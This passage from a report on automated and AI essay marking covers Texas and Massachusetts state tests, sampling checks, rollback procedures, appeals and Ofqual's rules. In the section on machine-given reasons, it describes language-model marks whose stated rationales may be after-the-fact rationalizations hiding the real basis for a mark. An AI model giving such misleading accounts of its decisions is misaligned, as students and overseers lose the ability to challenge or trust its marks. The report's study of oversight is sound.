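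On the random sample of short answers, the engine's score matched the final human score 87% of the time, slightly more often than two people matched each other (85%). On the low-confidence answers, the engine's match rate fell to 73% and the rate between two people fell to 79%. The routing found answers that the engine scored badly, but people also found them harder to score. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that many of these answers are on the border between two scores. The assumption in the example above, that people make more errors on the doubtful answers than on the whole cohort, seems right.

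Some answers received an automatic zero without any person reading them. These were blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, and essays mostly copied from the question or reading passage. They made up about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those by third-graders (about 8 or 9 years old). The engine's agreement figures exclude these answers, so a wrong automatic zero would not show up in them.

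The agency is also considering whether to stop sending answers with unfamiliar words to people, because human scorers nearly always give them zero. But about 3% of the 1,868 third-grade essays in this group earned points for their ideas. Under the current rules for answers that skip human scoring, those 50 or so children would have received no points.

### What the Dallas rescoring can show

Schools and parents in Texas can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas school district sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35% received higher scores. The year before, the district requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers, and about 43% gained points. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing their English test to passing it.

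The district chose which tests to send, just as English schools choose which grades to challenge, so the 35% isn't an error rate. The state charges $50 for each test whose score doesn't change, which gave the district good reason to send those with surprisingly low scores.

The rules also allow scores to rise but not fall, so a lower second score counts as "no change". In the spring 2024 data, two people scoring the ideas in the same essay from 0 to 3 disagreed 31–40% of the time. If the second score were higher in half of those cases, rescoring would raise the scores of roughly 16–20% of randomly chosen essays, even if people had scored them all the first time. According to the agency, some of the rescored answers had first been scored by people.

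The agency's reassurance has the opposite weakness. Schools across the state had sent in about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed. That is about 0.2% of all the tests, but it isn't the error rate either, because nobody rescored the other 99%. Only a random sample can give the error rate, and Texas already has people score a random tenth of answers.

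Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent for rescoring, 85% gained points, and nearly 40% gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Careful selection could explain the high success rate, but such large gains suggest a specific fault, or at least a kind of answer that the engine and the rescorers score very differently. The automatic zeros are one possible cause to check, since they were most common in third grade the year before. Reading a random sample of low-scoring third-grade essays, including the automatic zeros, would show how common the problem was.

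A group of school districts had already sued the state, partly over automated scoring, and lost on appeal in July 2025. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025) reversed a lower court's ruling that blocked the state's A-to-F ratings of schools. It also rejected the argument that the test was not "valid and reliable", according to ABC13's *State appeals court rules TEA can release 2024 A-F ratings*. The court noted that the state's experts had defended automated scoring in detail. On the rescoring, it said a changed score shows that the engine and a person disagreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

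That is correct about a single essay, but a large random sample with several careful human readings would show whether the engine was usually too harsh. The ruling settled a dispute about school ratings on the evidence the districts brought, and it didn't establish how many students had received a wrong score.

### How routing fails

The worst errors at level 4 are those the model makes with high confidence, because those answers are not sent to a person. In the cohort, 180 of the 6,000 answers that nobody reads are marked wrongly. Some of these errors will have a common cause, such as a mark scheme that leaves out a valid answer. In an earlier test by the Amsterdam group, GPT-4o took marks off students who had written "you cannot divide by 0" because the scheme required them to mention "division by zero" explicitly. A model that applies a scheme this literally may do so in all 20 runs, which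 would give the wrong mark full confidence.

Fixed rules can fail in the same way. The Texas Tribune reports that in 2026, Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 students after experts reviewed very short typed answers that "may not fit neatly into the original rules". The scoring engine had not marked these answers, so the case is not evidence against it, but it does show how many students can lose credit when nothing flags doubtful answers.

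People can find the software's confident errors only by checking a random sample of the answers it marked confidently. A sudden fall in the share of answers sent to people is also a warning sign. If it drops from 40% to 15% on a new exam, the questions may be easier, or the software may be overconfident about answers unlike those it was tested on.

A second problem is that one examination can end up with two marking standards. On the low-confidence answers to a two-point question for Texas tenth-graders, people gave an average of 1.41 and the engine 1.17. On a third-grade question, people gave 1.15 and the engine 1.34. Two students could therefore write almost equally good answers, one just above the confidence threshold and one just below, and get different scores because only one went to a person. An organisation can check for this by having people also mark a few hundred answers just above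 the threshold and seeing whether their marks are consistently higher or lower than the engine's.

Routing may also treat groups of students differently. Suppose second-language writers produce 1,000 of the cohort's answers, and the AI sends 600 of these to people because the phrasing is less common. If it also sends 3,400 of the other 9,000 answers, the rates are 60% and 38%. The higher rate could help second-language writers, since a person is more likely to understand an unusual sentence. It could also hurt them if people mark more harshly than the AI. As with alerts, a group whose answers rarely go to people may be worse off, so the organisation also has to check answers from each group that no person has read.

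The Texas report shows that the engine agreed with people about equally often regardless of students' sex, ethnicity, family income or English proficiency, but it doesn't give the share of each group's answers that went to people. Korthals and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in SURE but leave the question open.

The last problem is that someone who marks only doubtful answers all week sees few ordinary ones to compare them with. They may start to treat a muddled but adequate answer as good because the rest of the queue is worse, or become suspicious of every answer because they know why it is there. Seeds drawn from ordinary answers would reveal this drift. As with alerts, mixing ordinary answers into the queue should help, and 500 of them would add 25 hours of marking in the cohort. Texas gets this benefit from its random sample, which makes up about a third of what its scorers read.

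Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise as a risk when people do less marking. Examiners learn what a typical answer looks like by marking hundreds of them, and new examiners at level 4 might never do so. If the machine failed its checks halfway through a session, marking the 6,000 ordinary answers by hand would take about 300 hours of experienced examiners' time.

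## Level 5: marks released without a person reading each answer

At level 5, the software's mark goes out for every answer, including those that it would flag as doubtful and leave to a person at level 4. People may check a sample or watch the statistics, or do neither. Schools have accepted this for decades on multiple-choice questions, but its use on essays is more recent. England's rules don't allow AI to be the only marker, so most of the experience with essays comes from American state tests.

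Strictly speaking, several of those tests are at level 4, because people still mark up to a quarter of the answers. Marks for the other answers are released without a person reading them, as at level 5, so only those answers are relevant here.

### Answer sheets and essays

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, trace automated marking to the test-scoring machines that IBM introduced in the 1940s. These machines compare each answer with a key, so the main risk is a wrong key. Education Week (2003) reported a warning from the researchers Rhoades and Madaus that testing was "ripe for the proliferation of undetected human error".

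If the key to one question is wrong, all 10,000 students in the example cohort may get the wrong mark for it, but correcting the key and running the answers again takes minutes. Level 5 is safe on fixed-format questions partly because mistakes are so easy to reverse. With essays, someone has to work out which ones the machine misjudged, and then people have to read them.

*Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), from the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, lists two advantages of machine-marked essays: they can be scored quickly, and the same algorithm is applied to everyone. The department had tried a scoring engine on nearly 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests after the official results were out. The engine met or exceeded the criteria on nearly all measures.

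Uniformity is an advantage because human markers can disagree a lot. Rhode Island uses the Massachusetts tests, and one contractor scores both states' answers in a single pool. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) shows that two people gave the same score to only about 60% of short reading answers from 3rd- and 4th-graders (roughly ages 8 to 10), on a scale of 0 to 3. Their QWK was 0.61 on one question and 0.67 on the other. On the essays used to test the scoring engine, the QWK between the engine and people was at least 0.79. The figures show that human marking is a modest standard to beat on some questions, but not that the engine is better than people, because the tasks and scales were different.

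Level 5 cuts marking in the cohort from 500 hours to almost none, but results may not come out that much sooner because they can depend on other steps. New Jersey's students finished a new set of machine-marked tests on 29 May 2026, and their score reports came out on 18 September, nine days after the state adopted the boundaries between performance levels, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports*.

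### How much of the writing people still read

In New Jersey around 2016, one person and one machine scored each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. By 2025, a machine alone scored about 90% of the essays, state officials say in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*.

For the 2026 tests, the state hired a new contractor, Cambium, which assumed in its proposal that 25% of responses would go to people, leaving about 75% to the machine. This planning figure covered all responses, not just essays. The software sends people the answers it classes as "unusual" or "borderline". The engine was trained on scores that people gave to practice tests the previous autumn, and officials stress that it is not generative AI.

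Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a consulting firm, says he is comfortable with machines scoring about 80% of writing, but that the systems still need people as a backup. The president of the state's largest teachers' union wants a person to reassess the writing of any student who fails. Texas has adopted a similar idea, and people there now automatically re-mark essays by students who fall one point short of the next level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Re-marking near a boundary checks essays where a wrong mark does the most harm, but it doesn't help a student whose essay should have earned six more points.

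Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes the two arrangements the state uses. In 10th grade, a machine and a person each score every essay. In grades 3 to 8, the machine gives the first score and people read only a tenth of the essays.

| Test | Essays scored by a machine alone | Essays a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, about 2016 | None | All |
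| New Jersey, 2025 | About 90% | About 10% |
| New Jersey, 2026 (planned, all responses) | About 75% | About 25% |
| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | About 90% | About 10% |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | None | All |

The case for having a person read every answer is stronger when a test affects admission to a university or a country. On the writing test of the ACT, an American college admissions exam, the engine supplies one of two scores. *Operational validation evidence for the LanguageCert automated writing scoring system* presents the first phase of a longer programme of checks on one language test. It describes its results as foundational evidence that cannot replace later studies of precision and fairness. That order is sensible, provided the later studies are done before the machine marks alone.

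Parents may not know which arrangement applies. The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions* answers the question "How will writing be scored?" by describing the rubric and does not mention a machine. This matters for accuracy as well as openness, because people who don't know that a machine gave the mark have less reason to question an odd one.

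### From approval to release

The Rhode Island report describes in unusual detail how such a system runs. Measurement Incorporated operates the engine, a modern version of Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade.

The engine needs two models for each question, one for the development of ideas and one for the use of standard English. The company aims to collect 2,000 answers to each question from earlier trials, all scored by people, with at least 200 answers at each score. It uses about 85% of these to build the models. For each model, the software calculates roughly 850 features of each answer, tries hundreds of statistical methods, and combines the best.

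The company then tests the model on the remaining answers, about 280 to 310 for each trait. The main limits follow those of Williamson and colleagues, except that the minimum QWK with human scores is 0.65 instead of 0.70. Every approved model still cleared 0.70. The model for one 8th-grade question came closest to failing. QWK was 0.89 between two people and 0.80 between the engine and a person, a drop of 0.094 when the limit was 0.10.

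The company also compares scores for groups of students, and flags a model if a group's difference is at least 0.125 and statistically significant. It runs this test on groups as small as ten, where only a very large difference would be significant, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a small group has no such difference.

Engines fail such tests on some questions. ACT's *CRASE Essay Scoring Model Performance* (2023) reports that between 2016 and 2019, 92% of its engine's models met the benchmark for QWK and 85% met the one for exact agreement. An organisation that approved the engine once for all questions would also have used the models that failed.

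During live scoring, the software first sends human markers the answers that the model can't handle, such as those in another language, copied from the question or longer than 30,000 characters. The engine scores the rest and gives each score a confidence value. The 90% of these answers with the highest confidence keep the engine's score, and expert markers score the other 10%.

Human scorers in the same programme face continuous checks. About 5% of the answers they mark are seeds. If a scorer does badly on these, the company can void their scores from that period and send the answers to someone else. The report describes no comparable check on the engine once its models have passed.

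The last safeguard is a correction window, in which schools see preliminary results and can report problems. Massachusetts DESE's *Student Assessment Updates* give the 2026 timetable. Districts had their fuller English results by 18 June, could report discrepancies from 5 to 10 August, and learned of the general release on 22 September. The six-day reporting window was short and fell in the school holidays, but districts had already had seven weeks to review the results.

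### The Massachusetts error of 2025

Massachusetts students wrote about 750,000 essays for the 2025 state tests, known as MCAS. Districts received preliminary scores that summer, and in mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some didn't match the essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders.

Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. Two scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com report from September 2025, the state department then learned of the problem, its contractor Cognia investigated, and the roughly 1,400 affected essays, from 145 districts, got new scores by early August.

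The article also gives an average of one or two affected students in each of those districts. This conflicts with the other figures, since 1,400 essays over 145 districts averages nearly ten per district.

The department attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue. ClassCloud, an AI company that covered the case in its newsletter, reports that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found students losing points for quoting the passage without quotation marks. If this second-hand account is right, part of the problem was how the engine marked, which a technical repair wouldn't have fixed.

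The window worked because a teacher could compare the essays with the scores, and did so in July, so the correction came before families normally receive their full reports in the autumn. Massachusetts DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised MCAS Grades 3–8 ELA Tests* explains that from 2027, students in grades 3 to 5 will write two shorter "extended responses" instead of essays, and that schools will not receive individual students' extended responses. The 0 out of 7 was on the scale for those grades. The machine will still score this writing, and people will check a percentage of it, but teachers will no longer be able to make the comparison that exposed the 2025 error for the youngest students.

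#### Why the human checks didn't find it first

People checked 10% of the essays, but the check failed. The reason depends on which essays they read, and the official accounts differ on that.

The Massachusetts department describes a "read-behind", in which people give a second score to 10% of the essays. It told Boston.com that the purpose was to look for discrepancies between the two scores. The Rhode Island report, which covers the same scoring operation, says that people scored the 10% of essays for which the engine's confidence was lowest. It adds that this design produces no paired human and machine scores, so nobody could calculate how well the two agreed on that year's essays.

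If the Rhode Island account is right, the check had little chance of finding the fault. Low confidence picks out essays that fall between two neighbouring scores, and an essay that deserves a 6 but gets a 0 isn't one of them. If a fault cut off the text after the first line, for example, the engine might give the remaining line a very low score with high confidence, and the essay would never reach a person.

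If the check was a random 10%, people should have read about 140 of the 1,400 faulty essays, so the failure would lie in what happened to the scores they gave. With disagreement on, say, 40% of the 75,000 essays in the sample, there would be 30,000 differences, and only about one in 200 would come from the fault. The overall rate of agreement would look normal, but someone who sorted the differences by size and read the largest would probably have found the fault in an afternoon.

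Crocker-Roberge suggested that one human reading for every nine machine readings might not yet be enough. Which essays people read probably matters more than how many. A random 1% sample would have contained about 14 of the faulty essays, which is plenty if somebody checks every large disagreement in scores.

The approval tests probably would not have caught the error either. At the rate seen in Massachusetts, a test set of 290 essays would contain an average of about 0.5 faulty essays. If the fault was temporary, it may not have existed when the company ran those tests. The contractors had also moved to new platforms for testing, scoring and reporting that year. No official account links the move to the error, but a change of platform is a good time to add checks.

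### What a sample can rule out

If people check n randomly chosen answers and find no wrong marks, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. When a share p of all marks is wrong, the chance that all n answers have correct marks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

| Random answers checked, none wrong | Error rate could still be up to | Wrong marks in the cohort of 10,000 |
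|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A hundred clean checks sounds reassuring, but it allows as many wrong marks as the cohort's human markers would make.

The Massachusetts error affected 0.19% of essays. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two affected essays on average, with a 15% chance of containing none. The department would have needed a sample of about 1,600 to be 95% sure of including at least one. The sample size needed depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the size of the cohort, so 1,600 is a small sample from 750,000 essays but would be a large one for a university with 2,000 scripts.

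The rule also assumes that the checker can recognise a wrong mark on sight. This is reasonable for a one-word answer such as "oxygen". For an essay, the checker has to mark the answer without seeing the AI's mark, and the allowed difference between the two marks has to be set beforehand.

Checking statistics on the marks takes less work than reading the essays, but it is poor at detecting rare faults. If each of the 1,400 essays had lost three points, the state average would have fallen by less than 0.01 of a point. After the error came to light, officials rechecked the distribution of scores in random batches of essays. This would show a common or concentrated fault, but probably not one spread thinly across the state.

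The same figures are more useful when broken down by time. Had all 1,400 errors occurred within one run of 5,000 essays, the average for that run would have dropped by 0.84 points, an obvious change. The share of zeros in each hour's scoring is another good indicator. Two lines of code could also check that marks fall within the allowed range. This would catch the error in the pilot that Tian and colleagues studied, where a teacher found that the AI had marked some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10 points.

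People can also read the answers whose marks are most likely to be badly wrong. If 2% of the cohort gets zero, reading all 200 of those answers takes ten hours. This wouldn't reveal much about the overall error rate, but it would have found the Lowell essay.

Running the engine twice may be the best way to detect a temporary fault. Project Essay Grade should always give the same essay the same score, so an operator could score everything again on another day and list every essay whose score had changed, at almost no cost. If the fault in Massachusetts was temporary, a second run should have exposed it, unless the engine received the same damaged text both times. The method is less conclusive with a language model, because its marks vary a little even without a fault. This may become a practical problem because language models now supplement the older engines in large-scale testing, according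 to the Center for Assessment (2026).

### When nobody checks

In the running example, the machine gives 800 of the 10,000 answers the wrong mark. At level 5, all 800 stand until somebody complains. If students appeal against a tenth of them and win, 720 remain. With unaided human marking and the same rate of appeals, 270 would remain.

Even a tenth is optimistic, because if half the errors raised marks, all 80 corrections would have to come from the 400 students who lost marks. One in five of those students would have to suspect an error, appeal and succeed.

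Relying on complaints works better for large programmes than for small ones. If each wrong mark has a 1 in 500 chance of being noticed and reported, 1,400 wrong marks give a 94% chance of at least one report. An equally common fault in the smaller cohort would affect only 19 answers, with about a 4% chance of a report. Massachusetts had a determined teacher, but it also had many wrongly marked essays that somebody could notice.

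### One fault in every script

If 25 examiners each mark 400 of a cohort's 10,000 answers and one is a mark too harsh, 400 students lose a mark, whereas with an equally harsh machine all 10,000 would. Lowering the grade boundaries would correct this, but not harshness towards only some students. Julie Borst, who runs a campaign group for New Jersey's state schools, worries that students with unusual writing styles will lose marks because the software checks for certain words or a standard number of sentences. She offers no data, but such a fault would affect these students in every school.

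A model update can suddenly introduce the same error across many answers. The worst time for an update is halfway through marking. If a new version is half a mark harsher and takes over after 5,000 answers, the cohort has been marked to two standards, and no single set of grade boundaries is fair to both halves.

An update can do harm even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each mark 800 answers incorrectly, but only 400 of these are the same. The update has then corrected 400 marks and introduced 400 new errors, so 800 answers get a different mark than before.

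The safest policy is to freeze the version before marking starts and to treat any new version as a new marker. ACT did something similar when it built a new version of its engine in 2025, repeating the original validation studies to check that the new models performed as well as the old ones (ACT, 2026). A university that rents a language model from a provider has less control, since the provider may change or withdraw a version. It should at least record the exact version behind every mark, send the same 200 answers through the system every day, and treat any shift in their average mark as a reason to stop.

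### Rolling back

In Lowell, an error in three essays led to the discovery of the same error in about 1,400. To follow up a shared error, an organisation has to be able to trace the fault, withdraw the marks and replace them, and it has to prepare for this before marking begins. The following procedure might work for the cohort.

1. **Set the triggers.** Release stops automatically if the machine changes its mark on a fixed answer by more than the tolerance, if the share of zeros in any batch doubles, or if a random check turns up a difference of half the available marks or more. One very large error is enough to pause, because at level 5 it may have hundreds of copies. A report from a teacher or student should count as a trigger too.
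2. **Keep the evidence.** For every mark, store the version of the model, the time, the prompt if there is one, and the exact text that the machine received. Storing only the student's original file isn't enough, since the fault may lie in what happened to it on the way.
3. **Run the frozen version again.** Put all 10,000 answers through it. If the wrong marks change, the likely cause is a temporary fault or an unannounced update, and the list of changed marks shows whom it affected. If the same wrong marks come back, the model itself is at fault.
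4. **Find every affected answer.** Search by cause and not by complaint. If the machine rejects a particular method, look for that method in all the scripts, including those of students who seem content with their marks.
5. **Re-mark by hand.** Examiners mark the affected answers without seeing the old marks. If nobody can explain the fault, they have to re-mark everything.
6. **Correct what was built on the marks.** Totals, grade boundaries and published statistics may all need to change. In Texas, re-marking after release raised the official ratings of 11 school districts, The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports.
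7. **Repeat the trial.** The machine returns to live marking only after passing its approval tests again, with examples of the fault added to them.

The fifth step is the most likely to fail, because it needs trained markers at short notice. Re-marking the whole cohort takes 500 hours, or 20 hours each for 25 people. At the scale of Massachusetts, 750,000 essays at three minutes each would take 37,500 hours. The two states' shared scoring pool, which had about 390 markers in 2025, would need about two and a half weeks of full-time work, on top of the mathematics and reading answers that its markers already mark by hand.

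Those markers exist because the states still use people for so much else. An organisation that moved everything to level 5 would save their pay, but within a few years it would lose them and the senior examiners who train them. It would also lose the people whose marking sets the machine's standards, since an engine like the one in Rhode Island needs up to 2,000 human-marked answers for every new question. That is under 3% of the marking when more than 70,000 students answer each question, but it would be a fifth in the cohort.

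Having markers do the random checks is the most efficient way to keep them in practice. If 25 people each mark 40 randomly chosen answers every session, the work takes 50 hours in total. The sample of 1,000 is enough to show that the machine's error rate is between about 6% and 10%, and the markers correct around 80 wrong marks. Markers should pass a qualifying test before they start. Rhode Island's scorers have to match the agreed score on at least seven of ten answers and be within one point on the others.

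Marking forty answers a session isn't enough to make anyone an experienced examiner, so some of the 25 should also mark regularly elsewhere, for example on questions the organisation has kept at level 1. A yearly rehearsal would show whether the numbers are realistic. The organisation could pick a question, treat the machine's marks as void and time how long it takes to replace 500 of them.

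## Appeals, accountability and the law at each level

Massachusetts corrected about 1,400 essay scores together, so most of the students affected never had to complain. More often, a dispute begins with one student who thinks a mark is wrong. Contestability is a student's practical ability to learn how a mark was decided, challenge it and have it corrected. It is one of five principles the UK government wants regulators to apply to AI. Contestability gets harder to provide as people do less of the marking, though the difficulty changes from level to level.

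### One disputed essay

Suppose a student called Hannah gets 11 out of 20 for a history essay and thinks it deserved about 14.

At level 0, an examiner gave the 11 and can explain it by naming the mark scheme band the essay fits and the passages that put it there. If this is an A level, Hannah has to request a review through her school or college, because the boards don't accept requests directly from students, according to *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*. A different examiner then checks the marking for errors. Tes' *How many exam grades include marking errors?* reports that in summer 2025, reviewers found a marking error in 198,880 of the 513,045 exam components they checked, or 38.8%. Schools chose those components, though, and far fewer grades changed. If the reviewer finds no error, the 11 stands even if the reviewer would have given 12.

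At level 1, the examiner may have given Hannah's essay 14 and the machine 10, which set off an alert. A senior examiner may then have read the essay and set the mark at 11. In that case, Hannah's dispute is with the senior examiner, who should be able to defend the 11 without mentioning the machine. A third person should do the review. The board should have kept the original 14, since it is evidence in Hannah's favour.

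At level 2, the lecturer decides the mark, but AI may write the feedback explaining it. Suppose Hannah's essay gets 11 marks, but the feedback praises "a balanced argument with well-chosen evidence", which the mark scheme uses to describe work worth 13 to 15. Hannah will naturally quote this in her appeal, and the lecturer will have to defend the mark against a comment they approved. If the lecturer had written a one-line reason before seeing the AI's draft, such as "describes causes, doesn't weigh them", there would be a record of the basis for the mark.

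At level 3, the lecturer confirmed an 11 that the machine had suggested. The lecturer can probably give reasons for an 11, but if Hannah asks whether they would have given it without seeing the suggestion, they may not know. A record that the lecturer entered 11 before the suggestion appeared would settle the question. If the record shows that the essay was on screen for nine seconds, Hannah has a strong case that nobody marked it. In either case, the second reader should see neither the machine's suggestion nor the lecturer's mark.

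At level 4, Hannah first needs to know whether a person or the machine marked her essay. If the machine did, the reviewer will be the first person to read it. The usual rule, that reviewers leave a defensible mark alone out of respect for another examiner's judgement, works badly here because there was no examiner. If reviewers treat the machine's 11 the same way, Hannah may never receive any person's own view of her essay. It would be fairer for the reviewer to mark it from scratch. That creates a different unfairness if people are generally more generous than the machine, because students who appeal will gain marks that equally good students who don't appeal will miss. An organisation that notices this pattern should re-mark the question for everybody.

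At level 5, every student is in this position. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, raised a further problem with MPs in January 2026, in evidence published as the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). He asked what happens to the other candidates the AI marked if a person decides that it got one candidate's answer wrong: "Are they all wrong, even if they have not asked for a review?"

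In the example cohort, the machine gives 800 wrong marks. Suppose 200 of them, including Hannah's, have the same cause: the machine gives too little credit to essays that state their conclusion first. If the university corrects only Hannah's mark on appeal, 799 wrong marks remain, compared with 600 if it looks for the cause and re-marks every essay written that way.

### The reasons a machine gives

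A language model asked why it gave Hannah's essay 11 might reply that the essay lacks a counter-argument. Hannah can check whether that is true and whether the mark scheme rewards counter-arguments, but she can't tell by reading whether the missing counter-argument led the model to give 11. Williamson quotes a warning by Naismith and colleagues, who studied GPT-4's marking, that its rationales may be "rationalizations for decisions actually grounded in biasing features". The model might have based the mark on her short sentences and then given a more acceptable reason.

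If the stated reason for a low mark is a missing counter-argument, a university could test this by adding one to a copy of the essay, having the model mark it 20 times, and seeing whether the average rises. It would also need to test a copy with an irrelevant paragraph of the same length, because some models reward length. If both copies gain a mark, or neither does, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. This is too much work for every appeal, but it could be part of the trial before a system goes live.

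Researchers have developed methods for explaining a model's output from outside, such as estimating how much each word contributed to it. Williamson cites a 2024 judgement by Lottridge and colleagues that none of these methods could yet explain AI marks satisfactorily. Some use a second model to explain the first, and the second can misrepresent what the first did.

An expert can trace exactly how an older scoring engine, built on features its designers chose, reached its mark. The resulting explanation is accurate, but it may amount to "the essay used fewer linking words than most", which no examiner would accept as a reason for 11 out of 20.

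Some philosophers think that such complaints hold machines to an unfair standard. Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument Williamson summarises, accept that neural networks are opaque but say that people are hardly less so. An examiner may also decide on a mark first and find reasons for it afterwards, and nobody can observe the examiner's thinking directly. Maclure replies that this argument compares a machine with an isolated individual, whereas important human decisions are made within institutions that exist partly to correct individual failings. Adams adds that shared social norms let people make sense of each other's decisions even without an explanation.

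Maclure's reply seems right about marking. Seeds, team leaders and reviews all guard against an examiner whose private reasons are bad. The reply doesn't rule out using a machine within such an institution, since a board can also test a machine with seeds and have people review its marks, but it does mean that those people are necessary. A machine that marks alone lacks most of the safeguards that make an individual examiner's opacity tolerable, even if it gives a fluent justification for each mark.

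### Asking the same model again

A university short of markers might handle Hannah's appeal by running the model again. If the software always gives the same essay the same mark, the second run could only detect a temporary fault in the first.

If the model's marks vary between runs, running it again on appeal can change a mark by chance. Suppose the model gives Hannah's essay 11 on 80% of runs and 12 on the other 20%. Among many students in this position, a second run would raise the mark in 16% of appeals (0.8 × 0.2) and lower it in another 16%. None of those changes would reflect a better reading of the essay. If the university kept only the increases, about one in six of these students would gain a mark just by appealing.

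The second run would not correct a bias either, because a model that undervalues essays that open with their conclusion will probably do so every time. A model from another company is a slightly better check, but in the OpRaise tests the marks from the three companies' models agreed with each other more than with the examiners' marks.

Bauckham told the MPs that the right to challenge a grade, and to have "a different human being" look at the work, is a principle of natural justice. The reviewer has to be different so that the first marker's mistake doesn't decide the appeal, and human so that somebody can discuss the work and answer for the decision.

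### Who answers for the error

At every level, the student's complaint should go to the institution that issued the result. Hannah has no contract with the software company and may not know its name. In England, Condition D1 of Ofqual's *General requirements for regulated qualifications* also makes the awarding organisation responsible for ensuring that each qualification is fit for purpose, which includes validity, reliability and minimising bias. Buying in the marking doesn't transfer that responsibility to the supplier. Ofqual takes enforcement action against awarding organisations, and did so 26 times in 2025, according to Bauckham.

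Whether a marker should share the blame for a wrong mark depends on what they could have prevented. An examiner who misreads an essay at level 0 has made the error. At level 3, the lecturer confirms the mark but may have had little chance to get it right. In the earlier example of a university that paid for 100 hours to check 10,000 essays, staff had 36 seconds for each. Whoever approved that budget is more responsible for an unread essay than the lecturer who clicked "confirm". At levels 4 and 5, the people who chose the system, approved its trial results and set the threshold are responsible for the machine's marks, and their names should be recorded before marking starts.

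The supplier's share of the responsibility depends largely on the contract. A university needs the right to know which version of the system produced each mark and to see the logs after a fault. It should also agree in advance who pays for re-marking. At an invented rate of £25 an hour, re-marking the cohort by hand costs £12,500. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to its fee of £3,000, the university pays at least the remaining £9,500, even though it couldn't have detected the fault.

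Williamson notes that the public sees an examiner as having authority and sharing accountability with the board. An arrangement involving a supplier, a model and a monitoring team may be just as accountable formally, but students could find it hard to tell whom to ask.

### England: a person has to judge

Ofqual's rules for school and vocational qualifications are based on a 2009 Act of Parliament, according to its handbook. In September 2023, Ofqual told all awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks these rules. Ofqual (2024) later gave two reasons in its policy paper on regulating AI: marking decisions require human judgement, and bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair.

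Better software could weaken the second ground but not the first. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), a notice from an awarding organisation, quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a "person who undertakes marking or the review of marking." A model that made no mistakes would still not meet this definition, and running it a second time would not count as a review of marking. Gateway applies its ban on AI as the sole marker even to work that colleges mark themselves.

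The rule affects only some automatic marking. Ofqual's policy paper distinguishes AI from systems that only apply marking rules clearly set by human experts and can't adapt beyond them. The rule therefore allows software that gives a mark for the answer "oxygen" to work at level 5, but not a language model that marks essays.

Level 4 looks non-compliant for answers that only AI marks, even if people mark the rest of the paper. The student would still gain or lose marks on those answers without any human judgement, even if a board argued that AI wasn't the sole marker of the whole script.

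It is less clear whether the rules allow level 3. The policy refers to AI as a "sole" marker, and at level 3 a person confirms every mark. But Williamson's working paper for Ofqual says that AI as "a sole or primary marker" would break the current rules, and at level 3 the machine produces the first mark. The same paper calls the amount of human involvement needed for accountability a key regulatory question. A board would be unwise to introduce level 3 without asking Ofqual first.

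Level 1 has official support. Bauckham told the MPs that he was very positive about exam boards using AI for quality assurance, including to detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), written by two of its staff, describes AI as promising for this and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. It also describes exams as a social contract, in which students work for years and legitimately expect trained people to judge the result. That expectation could change, but a board that replaced its examiners with AI midway through a two-year course would break a promise to students, even if the new marks were more accurate.

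#### The revision of July 2026

Ofqual published a revised version of its approach on 16 July 2026. It keeps the same five objectives (fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation) but introduces the subject with more emphasis on efficiency, productivity and growth. The change is mainly in tone. The announcement *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, on the website of BATOD (an association for teachers of deaf children), states that Ofqual's "regulatory approach remains the same".

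Suppliers and assessment professionals welcomed the new tone. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a membership body for people who work with assessment technology, argues that it is time to move from policy to practice. It regards human oversight as part of using AI responsibly, not as a reason to avoid AI. It also points out that exam boards invented double marking and moderation because human markers are inconsistent.

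Its main example is a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. People marked the low-confidence responses, and an audit trail recorded every decision. This appears to be level 4, so an exam board in England that used it for live marks would probably break Ofqual's rule. An agreement rate just above 91% could also leave up to 900 disagreements in a cohort of 10,000, and their seriousness depends on how many marks apart the scores are. The audit trail matters more for an appeal, because it could show Hannah which version of the AI marked her essay and with what confidence, though not why the essay got 11.

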